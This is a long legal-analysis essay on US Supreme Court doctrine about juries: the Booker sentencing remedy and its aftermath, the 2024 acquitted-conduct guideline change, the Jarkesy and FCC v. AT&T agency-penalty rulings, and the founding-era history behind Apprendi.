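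Third, Breyer thought jury findings would make trials too complicated. An indictment for robbery might have to say whether the robber showed the gun, how badly he hurt anyone and whether he led the gang. A defendant who claimed he was never at the bank would have to dispute these details too. Jurors in a securities fraud case would have to calculate the loss, though the Commission asked judges only to estimate it. Stevens conceded that fraud would be difficult, but said most of the disputed facts were drug weights, guns and other things that juries can readily decide. Courts could also hold a second hearing before the jury after a conviction.

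The fourth reason concerned plea bargains, which accounted for 97.1 per cent of guidelines cases in the 2002 fiscal year. Stevens inferred that a jury requirement would change very little. Breyer replied that lawyers bargain based on what they expect to happen at trial, so the requirement would affect every case. He added that it would strengthen prosecutors, because a judge could no longer raise a sentence for facts the prosecutor had left out of the charge. For example, a prosecutor could decide whether to charge Booker with 92.5 grams or the full 658.5.

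Stevens answered that prosecutors and defence lawyers already bargained over which facts to put before the judge. He added that prosecutors have more leverage when they only have to show that a fact is more likely true than not. He seems right about the pressure on defendants, but this doesn't answer Breyer's worry that one prosecutor would be lenient where another would not.

Breyer's last reason was that the dissenters' system would make sentences harder to raise than to lower, because a jury would have to find any facts that raised a sentence, while a judge could still find facts that lowered it. Stevens accepted this but expected it to matter little, because the guidelines contained few reductions.

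History also supported the dissenters. In 1984 the Senate had voted 85 to 3 for binding guidelines, and in 2003 Congress had tightened appeals courts' control over departures from them. Scalia wrote that no headline about the Act would have read "Congress reaffirms judge-based sentencing". He found it ironic that the Court had saved a law meant to prevent discretionary sentencing by removing the provisions that prevented it. Breyer answered that Congress had wanted both binding guidelines and fact-finding by judges, and could no longer have both.

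That answer is fair, but I think it probably gives up the wrong half.

The Act's stated purpose was uniform sentences, and judicial fact-finding was a means to that end. Binding guidelines with jury fact-finding were also workable in many cases. The government conceded that 45 per cent of federal sentences involved no increases of this kind, and prosecutors had already begun to charge facts such as a leading role in a crime. Several states later kept binding ranges by using juries. Breyer wrote that "the ball now lies in Congress' court", but Congress has not restored binding guidelines.

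No party had asked for exactly this remedy. The New York Times reported that the Justice Department had suggested a form of advisory guidelines as a fallback. According to the paper, the department was relieved to keep the guidelines but worried that disparities might grow.

### The same findings after Booker

Both defendants went back for resentencing. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Booker, Freddie J* (2005), the judge again sentenced Booker to 30 years. This time he treated the guidelines as advisory and explained at length why the sentence fit the seriousness of the crime and Booker's long record.

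Fanfan did much worse, as his judge raised his sentence from 78 months to 210 in May 2005. The judge declined to re-examine the facts he had found the year before and treated the resulting range as advice. The federal appeals court in Boston affirmed the new sentence in *United States v. Fanfan*, in an opinion by Chief Judge Boudin (2006). Fanfan objected that the law had changed to his disadvantage after his crime. Boudin replied that Fanfan had faced a statutory maximum of 40 years when he committed it, so he could have imagined a sentence this long.

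Judges could lawfully keep finding most sentencing facts because of how *Blakely* defines the maximum sentence. Under binding guidelines, Fanfan was entitled to no more than 78 months unless someone found additional facts. Under advisory guidelines, the judge could impose up to 40 years on the verdict alone, so no further finding was legally necessary. In Scalia's example, this is like moving the unarmed burglar from a law that entitles him to no more than ten years to one that lets judges choose any sentence up to forty. Stevens complained in his dissent that the Court had effectively eliminated the right that *Apprendi* was meant to protect.

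The jury's finding of 500 grams had doubled Fanfan's statutory maximum from 20 years to 40, but his sentence of 17 and a half years was below even the lower maximum. The judge's findings affected his prison time far more, and the crack mattered most. The guidelines then counted a gram of crack as 100 grams of powder, so the crack that police seized at his arrest counted about ten times as much as all the powder.

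### How much force the guidelines kept

Scalia had predicted that review for unreasonableness would cause trouble. The guidelines would become mandatory again if appeals courts reversed every judge who rejected them, but would mean little if those courts approved any sentence a judge explained. He expected "a discordant symphony" of standards, and sentencing differences between judges did grow, though researchers dispute by how much. Lipez (2008), a federal appeals judge, described Antron Russell, a crack defendant whom courts had already sentenced three times.

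The Supreme Court worked out an answer over several cases. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), it let appeals courts presume that a sentence within the guidelines range was reasonable, as the Seventh Circuit had already done with Booker's sentence. But the trial judge may not start from that presumption and must decide whether the range suits the defendant.

*Gall v. United States* (2007) concerned a sentence below the range. Brian Gall had briefly sold ecstasy as a college student, left the conspiracy and built a law-abiding life. The range was 30 to 37 months in prison, and the judge gave him 36 months of probation. An appeals court held that only extraordinary circumstances could justify so large a difference, but the Supreme Court restored the sentence. It held that a judge must first calculate the range correctly and must explain the sentence, giving a stronger justification for a larger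 deviation. Appeals courts must defer to a reasonable sentence, whether inside or outside the range.

On the same day, *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007) allowed judges to depart from a guideline because they disagreed with its policy. Derrick Kimbrough's guideline range began at 19 years, but his judge thought the crack ratio produced excessive sentences and gave him 15. A year earlier, Boudin had told Fanfan that the ratio was effectively Congress's decision and courts could not disregard it. After *Kimbrough*, a judge who found the same amount of crack could let it count for much less in the sentence.

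These rulings loosened the guidelines, but *Peugh v. United States* (2013) showed that they still carried legal weight. Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud when the range for his conduct was 30 to 37 months. By his sentencing, the Commission had raised the range to 70 to 87 months, and he received 70. The Court held 5–4 that using the newer range violated the constitutional ban on increasing punishment after the crime. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that because judges must start from the range and usually stay near it, a higher range creates a significant risk of a longer sentence.

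The range has too little force to trigger the jury right but enough to trigger the ban on retroactive punishment, which is awkward. Sotomayor answered that the jury right depends on whether a finding legally changes the sentence a judge may impose, whereas the ban also covers a serious risk of harsher treatment. The distinction is consistent with the earlier cases, but drawing it means conceding that judge-found facts still have a large practical effect. In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), however, the Court held that defendants could not challenge advisory guidelines as unconstitutionally vague.

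The Commission has since adapted its manual to the advisory system. In November 2025 it removed most of the provisions on departures, because judges could use their wider discretion under *Booker* instead. Its cuts to the adjustments for particular crimes could also leave judges with fewer facts to find.

### Conduct of which a jury acquitted the defendant

Acquitted conduct is the hardest case for this system, because a jury has considered the fact and declined to find it. In *Watts* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to use such conduct in sentencing. Police had found crack in Vernon Watts's kitchen and two loaded guns in his bedroom closet. A jury convicted him of the drug crime and acquitted him of using a gun in connection with it, but the judge still counted the guns when sentencing him.

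The two majority opinions in *Booker* treated *Watts* differently. Stevens called it a narrow ruling on double jeopardy, the protection against being tried or punished twice for the same crime, and noted that the Court had decided it without full briefing or oral argument. Breyer cited it as evidence of the sentencing system that Congress expected to continue. Neither opinion overruled it, and appeals courts kept allowing judges to consider acquitted conduct at sentencing.

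Scalia thought *Booker* had left a constitutional problem. Suppose a jury convicts a man of selling a few grams of crack and acquits him of a large conspiracy, but the judge finds the conspiracy proved and imposes 15 years. If an appeals court would have reversed 15 years as unreasonable for the small sales alone, the judge's finding is legally necessary to the sentence, just as the finding of deliberate cruelty was in *Blakely*. In 2014 Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg wanted to hear *Jones v. United States*, which raised this argument, but were one vote short of the four needed. The argument seems strong for sentences far above what the conviction would support, though appeals courts would have to decide whether the sentence would be reasonable without the disputed finding.

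The Court faced the issue again in *McClinton v. United States* (2023). Dayonta McClinton helped rob an Indianapolis pharmacy when he was 17. A jury convicted him of the robbery but acquitted him of killing an accomplice shortly afterwards. The judge found it more likely than not that he was the killer and sentenced him to 19 years.

In June 2023, the Court declined to hear the case. Sotomayor wrote that the practice raised serious questions about fairness and about public confidence in verdicts, and that the Court might have to step in if the Commission did not. Kavanaugh, with Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, thought it appropriate to wait for the Commission. Justice Samuel Alito defended the practice, arguing that an acquittal does not establish innocence and that judges had long considered acquitted conduct.

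The U.S. Sentencing Commission voted unanimously in April 2024 to change the guidelines, citing the justices' suggestions and bipartisan bills in Congress. Since November 1, 2024, relevant conduct has excluded conduct for which the defendant was acquitted in federal court, unless that conduct also establishes, at least in part, the crime of conviction.

That exception matters most in large conspiracy cases, where one act can support several charges. In a Michigan federal court ruling published on FindLaw, defendants convicted of racketeering and drug conspiracies invoked the new text to challenge their guideline ranges. If a defendant is acquitted of a shooting as a separate crime, the judge may still count it toward his range if it helps to establish the conspiracy. An acquittal in state court doesn't exclude conduct from the range.

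Even when the exclusion applies, it covers only the calculation of the range. The U.S. Sentencing Commission said its manual did not take away a judge's statutory power to consider information about a defendant's conduct. A judge can therefore leave a killing the defendant was acquitted of out of the calculation and then go above the range because of it, although the judge would have to justify the increase. Criminal Legal News (2024) reported that the amendment did not apply to people already sentenced when the Commission adopted it, though the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2024) asked for comments on whether to extend it to them.

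The change would not have helped Freddie Booker. No jury heard about the additional 566 grams, so none acquitted him of possessing them, and a judge may still use uncharged conduct to calculate the range. A prosecutor with weak evidence for part of a crime may therefore do better to leave that part out of the indictment and raise it at sentencing than to charge it and risk an acquittal.

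## The agency penalty opinions from Jarkesy to the FCC ruling

*Booker* let judges keep finding facts because their findings no longer bound them to a sentencing range. Two decades later, the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not fine people for fraud in its own hearings, then used an idea similar to *Booker*'s to uphold the FCC's fines. Both agency cases arose under the Seventh Amendment. *Atlas Roofing*, the 1977 workplace safety case, had seemed to let agencies impose such penalties without a jury.

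Two later decisions instead favored a right to a jury, and they supplied the test the Supreme Court used in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024). In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the government sued a property developer in federal court for civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, and he asked for a jury. Although no court in the 1790s had tried anyone under a water pollution statute, juries had long tried government suits to collect penalties as a type of action for debt. The Court therefore treated the claim as "legal in nature", meaning it resembled the cases courts of law once heard. To decide whether a claim is legal, a judge compares the claim and the remedy with older ones and gives the remedy more weight.

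The government had brought Tull's case in an ordinary court, so the Court did not have to decide whether Congress could have sent it elsewhere. *Granfinanciera v. Nordberg* (1989) raised that issue. Bankruptcy trustees can recover property that a debtor transferred for too little before going bankrupt, and in 1984 Congress assigned these claims to bankruptcy judges, who lack life tenure and sat without juries. English courts of law had often heard such claims in the late eighteenth century. The Court held that Congress could not remove the jury by moving a traditional claim to a new tribunal. Some bankruptcy disputes, such as the order in which creditors get paid, have to go before one judge together, but a trustee could sue to recover property separately.

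The resulting test has two steps:

1. Is the claim legal in nature? If it isn't, the Seventh Amendment does not require a jury.
2. If it is, does the public rights exception apply? If so, Congress may still send the claim to a tribunal without a jury.

### The public rights exception

The exception began with a customs collector who failed to hand over public money. The Treasury seized and sold his land without going to court, and in 1856 the Supreme Court upheld the sale because governments had recovered money from their own collectors this way for centuries. In 1909 the Court upheld fines that customs officials imposed on a steamship company for bringing in immigrants with contagious diseases. In 1929 the Court let the President set tariffs on unfairly traded imports.

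Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in *Jarkesy*, listed the categories that the Court had recognised:

- collecting revenue
- customs and foreign commerce
- immigration
- relations with Indian tribes
- public lands
- public benefits, including pensions, payments to veterans and patents

Roberts described these as matters that Congress and the executive could historically have settled without any court. That makes sense for a pension, since the government need not have offered one. It fits the 1909 fines less well, because they took a private company's money as punishment. The Court had explained those fines by saying that nobody has a right to bring goods or people into the country, so Congress may attach any conditions it likes. Roberts did not claim to have defined the boundary between public and private rights, and he admitted that earlier opinions had been imprecise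 about it.

### Jarkesy's $300,000 penalty

George Jarkesy launched two investment funds that raised about $24 million from 120 investors between 2007 and 2010. The SEC accused him and his advisory firm, Patriot28, of misdescribing their investment strategies, lying about the funds' auditor and main broker, and inflating the funds' value to collect larger fees. It chose to try the case itself. An administrative law judge ruled against him in 2014, and in 2020 the commissioners imposed a $300,000 civil penalty and issued other orders. The Fifth Circuit threw out the whole decision in 2022, and the Supreme Court upheld the Fifth Circuit's ruling in June 2024 by six votes to three.

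Roberts thought the remedy nearly settled the first step. A court of equity could make a fraudster give back what he had taken, but only a court of law could make him pay extra as punishment. The penalties in the securities statutes are clearly meant to punish. In deciding whether to impose one, the SEC considers whether the conduct was deliberate or reckless, whether the person has broken securities law before, and whether others need deterring. Similar factors determine which of three penalty tiers applies, and the SEC can use the highest without showing that anyone lost money. It may give the money to victims but doesn't have to.

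The resemblance to common-law fraud confirmed this answer. Both common-law fraud and the SEC's claim concern people who misstate or hide important facts. Congress borrowed the word "fraud" from the common law, and courts regularly use common-law principles to interpret the securities statutes. But the SEC need not show that the lie harmed anyone, and it needs to prove its case only by a preponderance of the evidence, whereas the common law traditionally required stronger proof. These differences make the SEC's claim easier to prove, which gives a defendant more reason to want a jury, but they also make it less like common-law fraud.

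The resemblance mattered much more at the second step. The fines in *Atlas Roofing* were also civil penalties, so a punitive remedy alone could not explain why Jarkesy should get a jury when the roofing company did not. Roberts distinguished the cases by their underlying rules. The workplace safety regulations resembled a building code. An employer could leave a trench wall upright in solid rock, but had to slope it at 63 degrees in compacted angular gravel and 26 degrees in loose, rounded sand. Common-law courts had tried fraud since before the founding but had never enforced rules like these.

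This difference is real but may not be stable. An employer who lets a trench collapse on a worker closely resembles the careless defendant in an ordinary negligence suit. The safety rules differ from negligence mainly because their drafters used measurements and soil types, while the drafters of securities law used the word "fraud". If that is enough, Congress can avoid juries by writing detailed technical rules. It is also hard to see why the case against the developer in *Tull* was closer to a common-law suit than the cases against the employers in *Atlas Roofing*, except that the government happened to sue him in court.

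The SEC argued that *Granfinanciera* did not apply because the government was bringing this case, while the trustee in that one had pursued a private claim. Roberts replied that the government's presence had never been enough to make a right public. The SEC was regulating dealings between private people in a market that existed before the statute, and he called its action a common-law suit "in all but name". He also rejected efficiency as a reason to avoid a jury, since the government could always point to some small advantage in doing so.

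Roberts didn't overrule *Atlas Roofing*. He called its definition of public rights circular because it in effect defined them as rights the government enforces under a statute that creates public rights. He also left open whether *Tull* and *Granfinanciera* had already overruled it. Justice White, who wrote *Atlas Roofing*, had suggested in his *Granfinanciera* dissent that they might have.

### Gorsuch and Sotomayor on agency trials

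Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with Roberts but thought Jarkesy had lost more than a jury. Article III also entitled him to a judge with life tenure, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process entitled him to the ordinary procedures of a court. On this view, an agency could not solve the problem by adding a jury to its own hearings, because the presiding judge would still work for the agency bringing the case. Gorsuch compared the SEC's forum with colonial courts that sat without juries, where some judges also served as attorneys general.

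He supported this by describing how the SEC had handled the case. The agency gave Jarkesy 700 gigabytes of documents, which Gorsuch put at 15 to 25 million pages, and the administrative law judge gave him ten months to prepare. She then obtained six extra months to write her own decision, citing the size of the case. The commissioners took nearly six years over his appeal. While it was pending, enforcement staff opened confidential memos that the commissioners' advisers had written about it. Much of this supports better agency rules as strongly as it supports a jury, since an agency could give defendants more time and keep prosecutors out of its judges' files.

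Gorsuch went further than Roberts on precedent too. According to Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog, he said *Atlas Roofing* might have been the "high-water mark" of the movement toward agency adjudication. He objected that its idea of public rights had no basis in constitutional text or history.

Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Jackson. She thought *Atlas Roofing* decided the case, because Congress had created a duty owed to the public and given the government a penalty to enforce it. The Regulatory Review quoted her statement that the Court had "for the very first time" held it unconstitutional for an agency to adjudicate such a right, and noted that nobody on the Court had contradicted her. She read the older cases as examples of a general rule, while Roberts read them as a list of exceptions. For example, she thought the 1909 steamship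 decision applied to any power the Constitution gives Congress, but Roberts answered that it had relied specifically on Congress's unusually complete power over foreign commerce.

Sotomayor also relied on long practice. Roberts pointed out that the statute behind Jarkesy's penalty was barely a decade old, which is true but a bit narrow, since the workplace safety penalties dated from 1970. She seems to have the better argument about what *Atlas Roofing* meant. But Showalter, in *Jarkesy and Gravitational Pull*, describes the dispute as text and history against mixed precedent, and observes that the dissent made no argument from the text or the ratification period. Her reading would also let agencies impose almost any fine without a jury.

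She warned that the ruling put many other laws in doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) quotes her count of "more than 200 statutes" that let dozens of agencies impose civil penalties. That count doesn't show how many of the statutes would fail the test. Some fall within the listed categories, such as customs and immigration, and others enforce technical duties like the ones in *Atlas Roofing*.

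### Which agency orders Jarkesy covers

The holding in *Jarkesy* covers only civil penalties for securities fraud. The SEC may still seek them, but it has to sue in federal court, where the defendant can have a jury. The reasoning probably extends to other agencies that fine people for lying or for other conduct that courts of law once punished. It applies much less clearly to a fine for filing a form late, which is a punishment but has no obvious common-law equivalent.

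The SEC had also ordered Jarkesy and Patriot28 to stop breaking the antifraud rules, ordered the firm to give up earnings, and banned Jarkesy from the securities industry. The Court did not analyse these orders separately. Its distinction between punishing a wrongdoer and restoring the status quo suggests that agencies can still order people to stop or to hand back unjust gains. An industry ban is harder to classify. It isn't a money penalty, but it can cost someone far more than the $300,000 penalty did, and few people who lost a career this way would see it as only restoring the status quo. The ruling doesn't prove that the other orders were valid, since the Court affirmed a judgment that had thrown out all of them.

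### Location data and the FCC's fines

The Supreme Court returned to agency penalties in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), a dispute over mobile phone data. According to the opinion, AT&T and Verizon had sold their customers' locations through intermediaries to companies that provided services such as roadside assistance. In 2018 journalists reported that one of these companies, Securus, also located phones for the police. Officers were supposed to upload a warrant or similar document, but a Missouri sheriff had reportedly gained access with irrelevant paperwork. The FCC concluded that the carriers had not taken reasonable steps to protect the data. In April 2024 it ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. It also fined T-Mobile about $80 million and Sprint about $12 million.

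The FCC reached these figures without a trial. It sent each carrier a notice of the suspected violations, read the carrier's written response, and issued a "forfeiture order" stating the penalty. A company can contest the order in two ways. It can pay and then ask a federal appeals court to review the order, where judges sitting without a jury defer to the FCC's findings of fact. Or it can do nothing, and the Justice Department may sue for the money within five years in a district court, where the company gets a de novo trial, which gives no weight to the FCC's findings.

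The four carriers, whose orders came from the same investigation, paid and appealed, arguing that *Jarkesy* made the orders unconstitutional. The Fifth Circuit agreed with AT&T in April 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *5th Circuit Holds That Jarkesy Invalidates FCC Forfeiture Order Against AT&T*, 2025). It thought a jury trial after the order came too late, because by then the FCC had already found the facts, interpreted the law and "levied punishment". The D.C. Circuit ruled against T-Mobile and Sprint that August. The Second Circuit also ruled against Verizon, reasoning that the order did not itself compel payment, since the government would have to sue to collect.

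### Why a later jury was enough

On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. All three *Jarkesy* dissenters joined Roberts's opinion, as did Gorsuch. Roberts wrote that the Seventh Amendment requires only that a party can insist on a jury's final decision about the facts before the party's legal obligations become fixed, and that the jury need not sit at any particular stage of the dispute.

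He relied mainly on two cases. In *Meeker v. Lehigh Valley Railroad* (1915), the Interstate Commerce Commission could order a railroad to compensate overcharged customers, but a customer could enforce the order only by winning a jury trial. In *Ex parte Peterson* (1920), a judge appointed an auditor to report on disputed coal deliveries before a jury heard the case. The Court had allowed both arrangements because the jury still decided the facts in the end.

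Roberts thought the FCC's orders bound nobody, for several reasons:

- The FCC has no power to seize a company's assets or put a lien on its property.
- A company that doesn't pay incurs no further penalty, and the amount earns no interest.
- The FCC may not hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment.
- The government can force payment only by winning a de novo trial, where the FCC's findings have no effect.
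- The company can dispute the FCC's reading of the law at that trial, as well as its account of the facts.

The SEC, by contrast, could garnish Jarkesy's wages or collect through his tax return without first winning a trial. If it went to court to enforce its order, no jury could reconsider whether he had committed fraud.

The carriers pointed out that the statute refers to the FCC "imposing" a penalty, and provides that violators "shall be liable" for it. Roberts answered that such words only authorise a lawsuit. A patent infringer is also "liable" to the patent's owner, but need not pay until the owner sues and wins. The carriers then argued that an order still has a legal effect, because it allows the Justice Department to sue. Roberts compared the order to the letter an employee must get from a federal agency before suing over discrimination. That letter is a step towards a trial but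 decides nobody's rights.

In *Meeker* and *Peterson*, the earlier findings counted as evidence at trial, and the jury could rely on them if the other side didn't rebut them. The FCC's findings are not evidence at trial. Its procedure therefore protects companies more than those two cases required, and Congress could perhaps let a jury see an agency's findings without violating the Seventh Amendment. The court did not have to decide that question in its 2026 opinion.

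Roberts also did not apply the two-step test to the duty to protect location data. The statute already provided for a jury, so he didn't need to decide whether the nature of the claim meant the Constitution required one. Under a second procedure in the statute, which the FCC doesn't use in practice, the FCC or an administrative law judge holds a formal hearing and imposes a penalty that only an appeals court can review. That procedure looks much more like the SEC's, and the ruling gives the FCC little reason to revive it.

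### The pressure to pay

The carriers also argued that the choice between paying and waiting was unfair. If they paid, they gave up a jury for guaranteed review by judges who would defer to the FCC. If they waited, they would have an unpaid order from the agency that regulates them, with no guarantee that a trial would ever clear their names. As the Congressional Research Service summarises it, no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator". The Court has long held that the government may not make a constitutional right too burdensome to use, and the carriers said the FCC had done so.

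Roberts answered that the Seventh Amendment applies only to suits, so there is no jury right to burden until the Justice Department files one. He also reasoned that a carrier complaining that it was never sued would be like a criminal defendant complaining that the prosecutor had dropped the charges.

Roberts also thought the pressure was too weak to matter. The FCC could not later use the unpaid order against a carrier. It could bring up the underlying facts in another proceeding, but the carrier could dispute them again, and the earlier findings would get no special weight. The only remaining pressure was damage to the carrier's reputation. Roberts compared this with plea bargaining, where the Court has allowed prosecutors to offer a lighter sentence to defendants who give up a trial. In *Chaffin v. Stynchcombe* (1973), the Court accepted that a defendant may face such a choice even when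 a jury conviction is certain or likely to bring a longer sentence. Roberts reasoned that if the prospect of extra years in prison does not unlawfully discourage people from using their right to a jury, the uncertain prospect of bad publicity cannot do so either.

The comparison with plea bargaining is convincing about the pressure people face, but less so about what they get by resisting. A defendant who refuses a plea bargain normally gets a trial unless the prosecutor drops the case. A carrier that refuses to pay may wait five years under a published finding that it mishandled its customers' data, and a jury may never test that finding. Roberts could fairly say that the carrier owes nothing in the meantime, and that the amendment protects people in suits over money. But plea bargaining is not a very reassuring model for a jury right, because almost all federal defendants plead guilty.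 If companies respond to FCC orders in the same way, few juries will hear these cases.

Commentators disagreed about who had won. The Volokh Conspiracy's *CJ Roberts Agrees with AT&T and Verizon, But Rules For FCC* (2026) predicts that carriers will refuse to pay and that the FCC lacks the resources to take them all to court. Harold Furchtgott-Roth, writing for the Hudson Institute, complained that the ruling gives companies no recourse against a finding that they broke the law. Both could be right, because the ruling makes it easier for a company to avoid paying but gives it no way to demand a jury trial that could clear it.

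### Thomas's dissent and the refunds

Thomas agreed with the majority about how the law should work in future. He dissented because the law had not worked that way when AT&T and Verizon paid. The FCC's orders told them to pay within 30 days, and its regulations described payment as mandatory. The orders did mention a jury trial, but in them the FCC also argued that Congress could place these penalties entirely outside the Seventh Amendment. Thomas thought a company might reasonably have feared a further penalty for defying such an order.

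He also doubted that the carriers could have got the trial Roberts described. Several courts had refused to let defendants challenge the FCC's view of the law in collection suits, and the government could choose where to sue among the places these national companies operated. One of those courts was the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from AT&T's home state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Fifth Circuit Won’t Rehear AT&T Fine Case*, the court discussed that restriction in its April 2025 decision but removed the passage when it reissued the decision. Thomas added that no carrier had ever received a jury trial in a collection suit. Roberts declined to speculate about where the government might have sued, because the carriers had not raised the point.

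Thomas seems right that the FCC gave the carriers a misleading picture of their obligations. The Volokh Conspiracy goes further, accusing the government of changing its case on appeal to the Supreme Court. That is probably overstated, because the Second Circuit had already accepted in 2025 that the orders did not compel payment. The Department of Justice's *FCC v ATT Petition* (2025) also described the choice between paying and waiting for a jury. But the government's argument differs from the one in the 2024 orders, and the carriers had paid more than $100 million by the time the Court adopted it.

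The majority left open whether AT&T and Verizon could get their money back. The Court sent AT&T's case back to the Fifth Circuit, where AT&T can ask for a refund, but it affirmed the Second Circuit's decision against Verizon, which left Verizon no case in which to ask. In its *Petition for Rehearing* (2026), Verizon sought a small change to the judgment so that the Second Circuit could consider whether the order had misled the company. The justices refused, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Denies Verizon Bid to Pursue Refund on FCC Fine*. AT&T is therefore better placed to recover its money than Verizon, even though the justices reversed AT&T's victory and the two companies received orders in the same words. T-Mobile and Sprint raised different questions in T-Mobile's *Cert Petition* (2026), including how to apply the statute's cap on penalties.

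### One penalty under both procedures

Suppose an agency accuses a small company of lying to its customers and sets a $500,000 penalty. The agency's officials think the chance that the company lied is slightly above 50%, while a jury would put it slightly below.

Under the SEC's old procedure, an administrative law judge hears the case and the commissioners approve the result. The company owes $500,000, and the agency can start collecting without a court's help. If the company appeals, the appellate judges ask only whether a reasonable person could have reached the agency's finding, so the company loses a close case.

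Under the FCC's procedure, the company gets less of a hearing at the start, since it can only respond in writing. The officials reach the same conclusion, but this time the company owes nothing. If it pays anyway and appeals, it will probably lose for the same reason as before. If it waits and the Justice Department sues, the jury finds in its favour and it keeps the $500,000. If the department never sues, it also keeps the money, though nobody outside the agency has decided whether it lied.

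The company doesn't know in advance what a jury would decide. If it expects the government to sue, rates its chances at trial as even, and would spend $300,000 on lawyers, going to trial would cost it $550,000 on average, which is the legal fees plus half of the $500,000 penalty. It would do better to pay the penalty, even though the FCC can't force it to.

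## Why the courts acted

In *Booker*, Justice Stevens attributed the Court's new rule about juries, set out in *Apprendi*, to "new circumstances" rather than to tradition. He accepted that American judges had commonly found facts that led them to choose a heavier sentence. But legislatures had begun to pass laws under which a judge's finding raised the range of sentences itself, a trend the Court first recognised in *McMillan v. Pennsylvania* (1986). As these increases grew, Stevens wrote, the verdict on the underlying crime mattered less, and judges came to set the upper limit of the sentence.

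Justice Stevens's opinion for the Supreme Court in *United States v. Booker* gives five examples of how much a finding could raise a sentence, including those of Booker and Fanfan. In *Jones v. United States* (1999), a carjacking case, a finding that a victim was seriously hurt raised the maximum from 15 years to 25. In another case, a judge's findings raised the sentence from about 54 months to life, and in a third they raised the actual sentence from 57 months to 155 years. Stevens presumably chose these cases because they were extreme, and he took the last two from dissents by appeals judges. Nearly half of federal sentences involved no such increases, and many of the rest must have involved much smaller ones.

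Calling this a loss of power by the jury is also a little odd, because under the old discretionary system a verdict against Booker would have allowed any sentence from ten years to life, and the jury would have had no further say. Klein (2005), in *The Return of Federal Judicial Discretion in Criminal Sentencing*, concedes that guidelines did not take over any particular fact-finding that juries had been doing. She defends the rule by arguing that a fact which always requires a higher sentence works as an element of the crime, whatever the legislature calls it. Her argument is about the kind of fact involved, so it applies equally to an increase of one month and an increase of thirty years.

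The dates also count against Stevens's account. The federal guidelines took effect in 1987. Ten years later, in *Watts*, Scalia, Souter, Thomas and Ginsburg all let judges count acquitted conduct at sentencing, and within three more years all four had joined Stevens in *Apprendi*. Enhancements had not suddenly grown between the two cases. Thomas's change of vote mattered most. In 1998 he joined the four future *Apprendi* dissenters to let a judge find Almendarez-Torres's earlier conviction. The next year he joined the majority in *Jones*, who read the carjacking law to require a jury finding on injuries, partly to avoid reducing juries to "low-level gatekeeping".

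Appointments also help explain why the Court decided the issue differently in *Apprendi* in 2000 than in *McMillan* in 1986. In *McMillan*, the Court voted five to four to let a judge find that a defendant had visibly possessed a gun, which triggered a five-year minimum sentence. Stevens dissented, and the other four members of the *Apprendi* majority all joined the Court after that decision. The growth of enhancements probably explains why the issue kept reaching the justices, but not why the outcome changed.

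Scalia and Thomas generally held that the Constitution keeps its original meaning, so it is surprising that they joined Stevens's opinion, which relied on new circumstances. *The Blakely Revolution, Justice Scalia, and the Living Constitution*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, calls his account the "most honest explanation" of the rulings and offers two guesses about why the two justices joined it. One is that both would create a new rule when a change in technology or practice threatened an old protection, as Scalia had done in *Kyllo v. United States*, on the use of thermal imaging to examine a home. The other is that they preferred clear rules to balancing tests, and the opponents of *Apprendi* never proposed a clear rule that protected the jury.

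The second guess fits Scalia's scorn in *Blakely* for the "too far" test and his refusal to extend the rule to mandatory minimums. A justice worried mainly about the declining importance of juries would probably have extended it.

### Juries and sentences at the founding

Klein describes a colonial system in which English law fixed the sentence for each felony, usually death, or a fine based on the value of the stolen property. A defendant could tell from the charge what sentence a conviction would bring, and the judge imposed it. This history supports the *Apprendi* rule because the jury decided every fact that determined the punishment.

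The system did not last long in America. When the First Congress created 22 federal crimes in 1790, it required hanging for only six. For most of the 22, it set only a maximum prison term, and the judge could choose any sentence up to that limit. The same Congress had proposed the Sixth Amendment the year before, so its members evidently saw no conflict between the jury right and broad discretion for judges.

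Later statutes offer a closer comparison with Apprendi's case. In the nineteenth century, many laws raised both the minimum and the maximum sentence if, for example, a burglary happened at night or the stolen goods were worth more than a certain amount. Prosecutors had to include that fact in the charge and prove it to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. Klein cites decisions from Georgia in 1879 and Wisconsin in 1885. These decisions came too late to be direct evidence of what people meant in 1791, but the history supports *Apprendi* fairly well, since New Jersey's hate-crime law worked in much the same way as the earlier statutes.

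Historical practice supports *Blakely* less clearly. The early laws fixed a sentence or gave the judge an open range. They seem to have had no equivalent of a sentencing table, where a judge's findings moved the defendant from one range to another. Scalia compared the top of a guideline range with the maximum in an old burglary statute. O'Connor roughly saw guidelines as a way of organising the discretion that judges had held since 1790. Klein thinks that basic logic and a "cursory knowledge of history" made the result in *Blakely* unavoidable. That seems too confident, since the historical practice doesn't show whether Scalia's or O'Connor's view is right.

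The dispute over mandatory minimums shows how little one can infer from the absence of old cases. In *Harris v. United States* (2002), the justices who upheld judicial fact-finding pointed out that nobody had found historical evidence of juries deciding facts that raised only the minimum sentence. They cited research by Klein and Nancy King. Klein answers that there was no such evidence because, under the older statutes, any fact that raised the minimum also raised the maximum.

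Stevens and O'Connor disagreed about *Apprendi*, but both assumed that judges had enjoyed wide sentencing discretion almost everywhere since soon after the founding. Bowman argues in *Debacle* (2010) that this is wrong and that power over sentences moved among judges, juries and legislatures at different times and in different states. As late as 1960, juries set sentences for ordinary felonies in roughly a quarter of the states. If he is right, neither side can claim a single national tradition.

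The Court's treatment of prior convictions is the clearest sign that history did not decide these cases. Klein includes a second offence among the facts that nineteenth-century prosecutors had to prove to a jury. If the Court had followed that practice, it would have abolished the exception for prior convictions in 2000, when it struck down New Jersey's procedure, but it has kept the exception since then.

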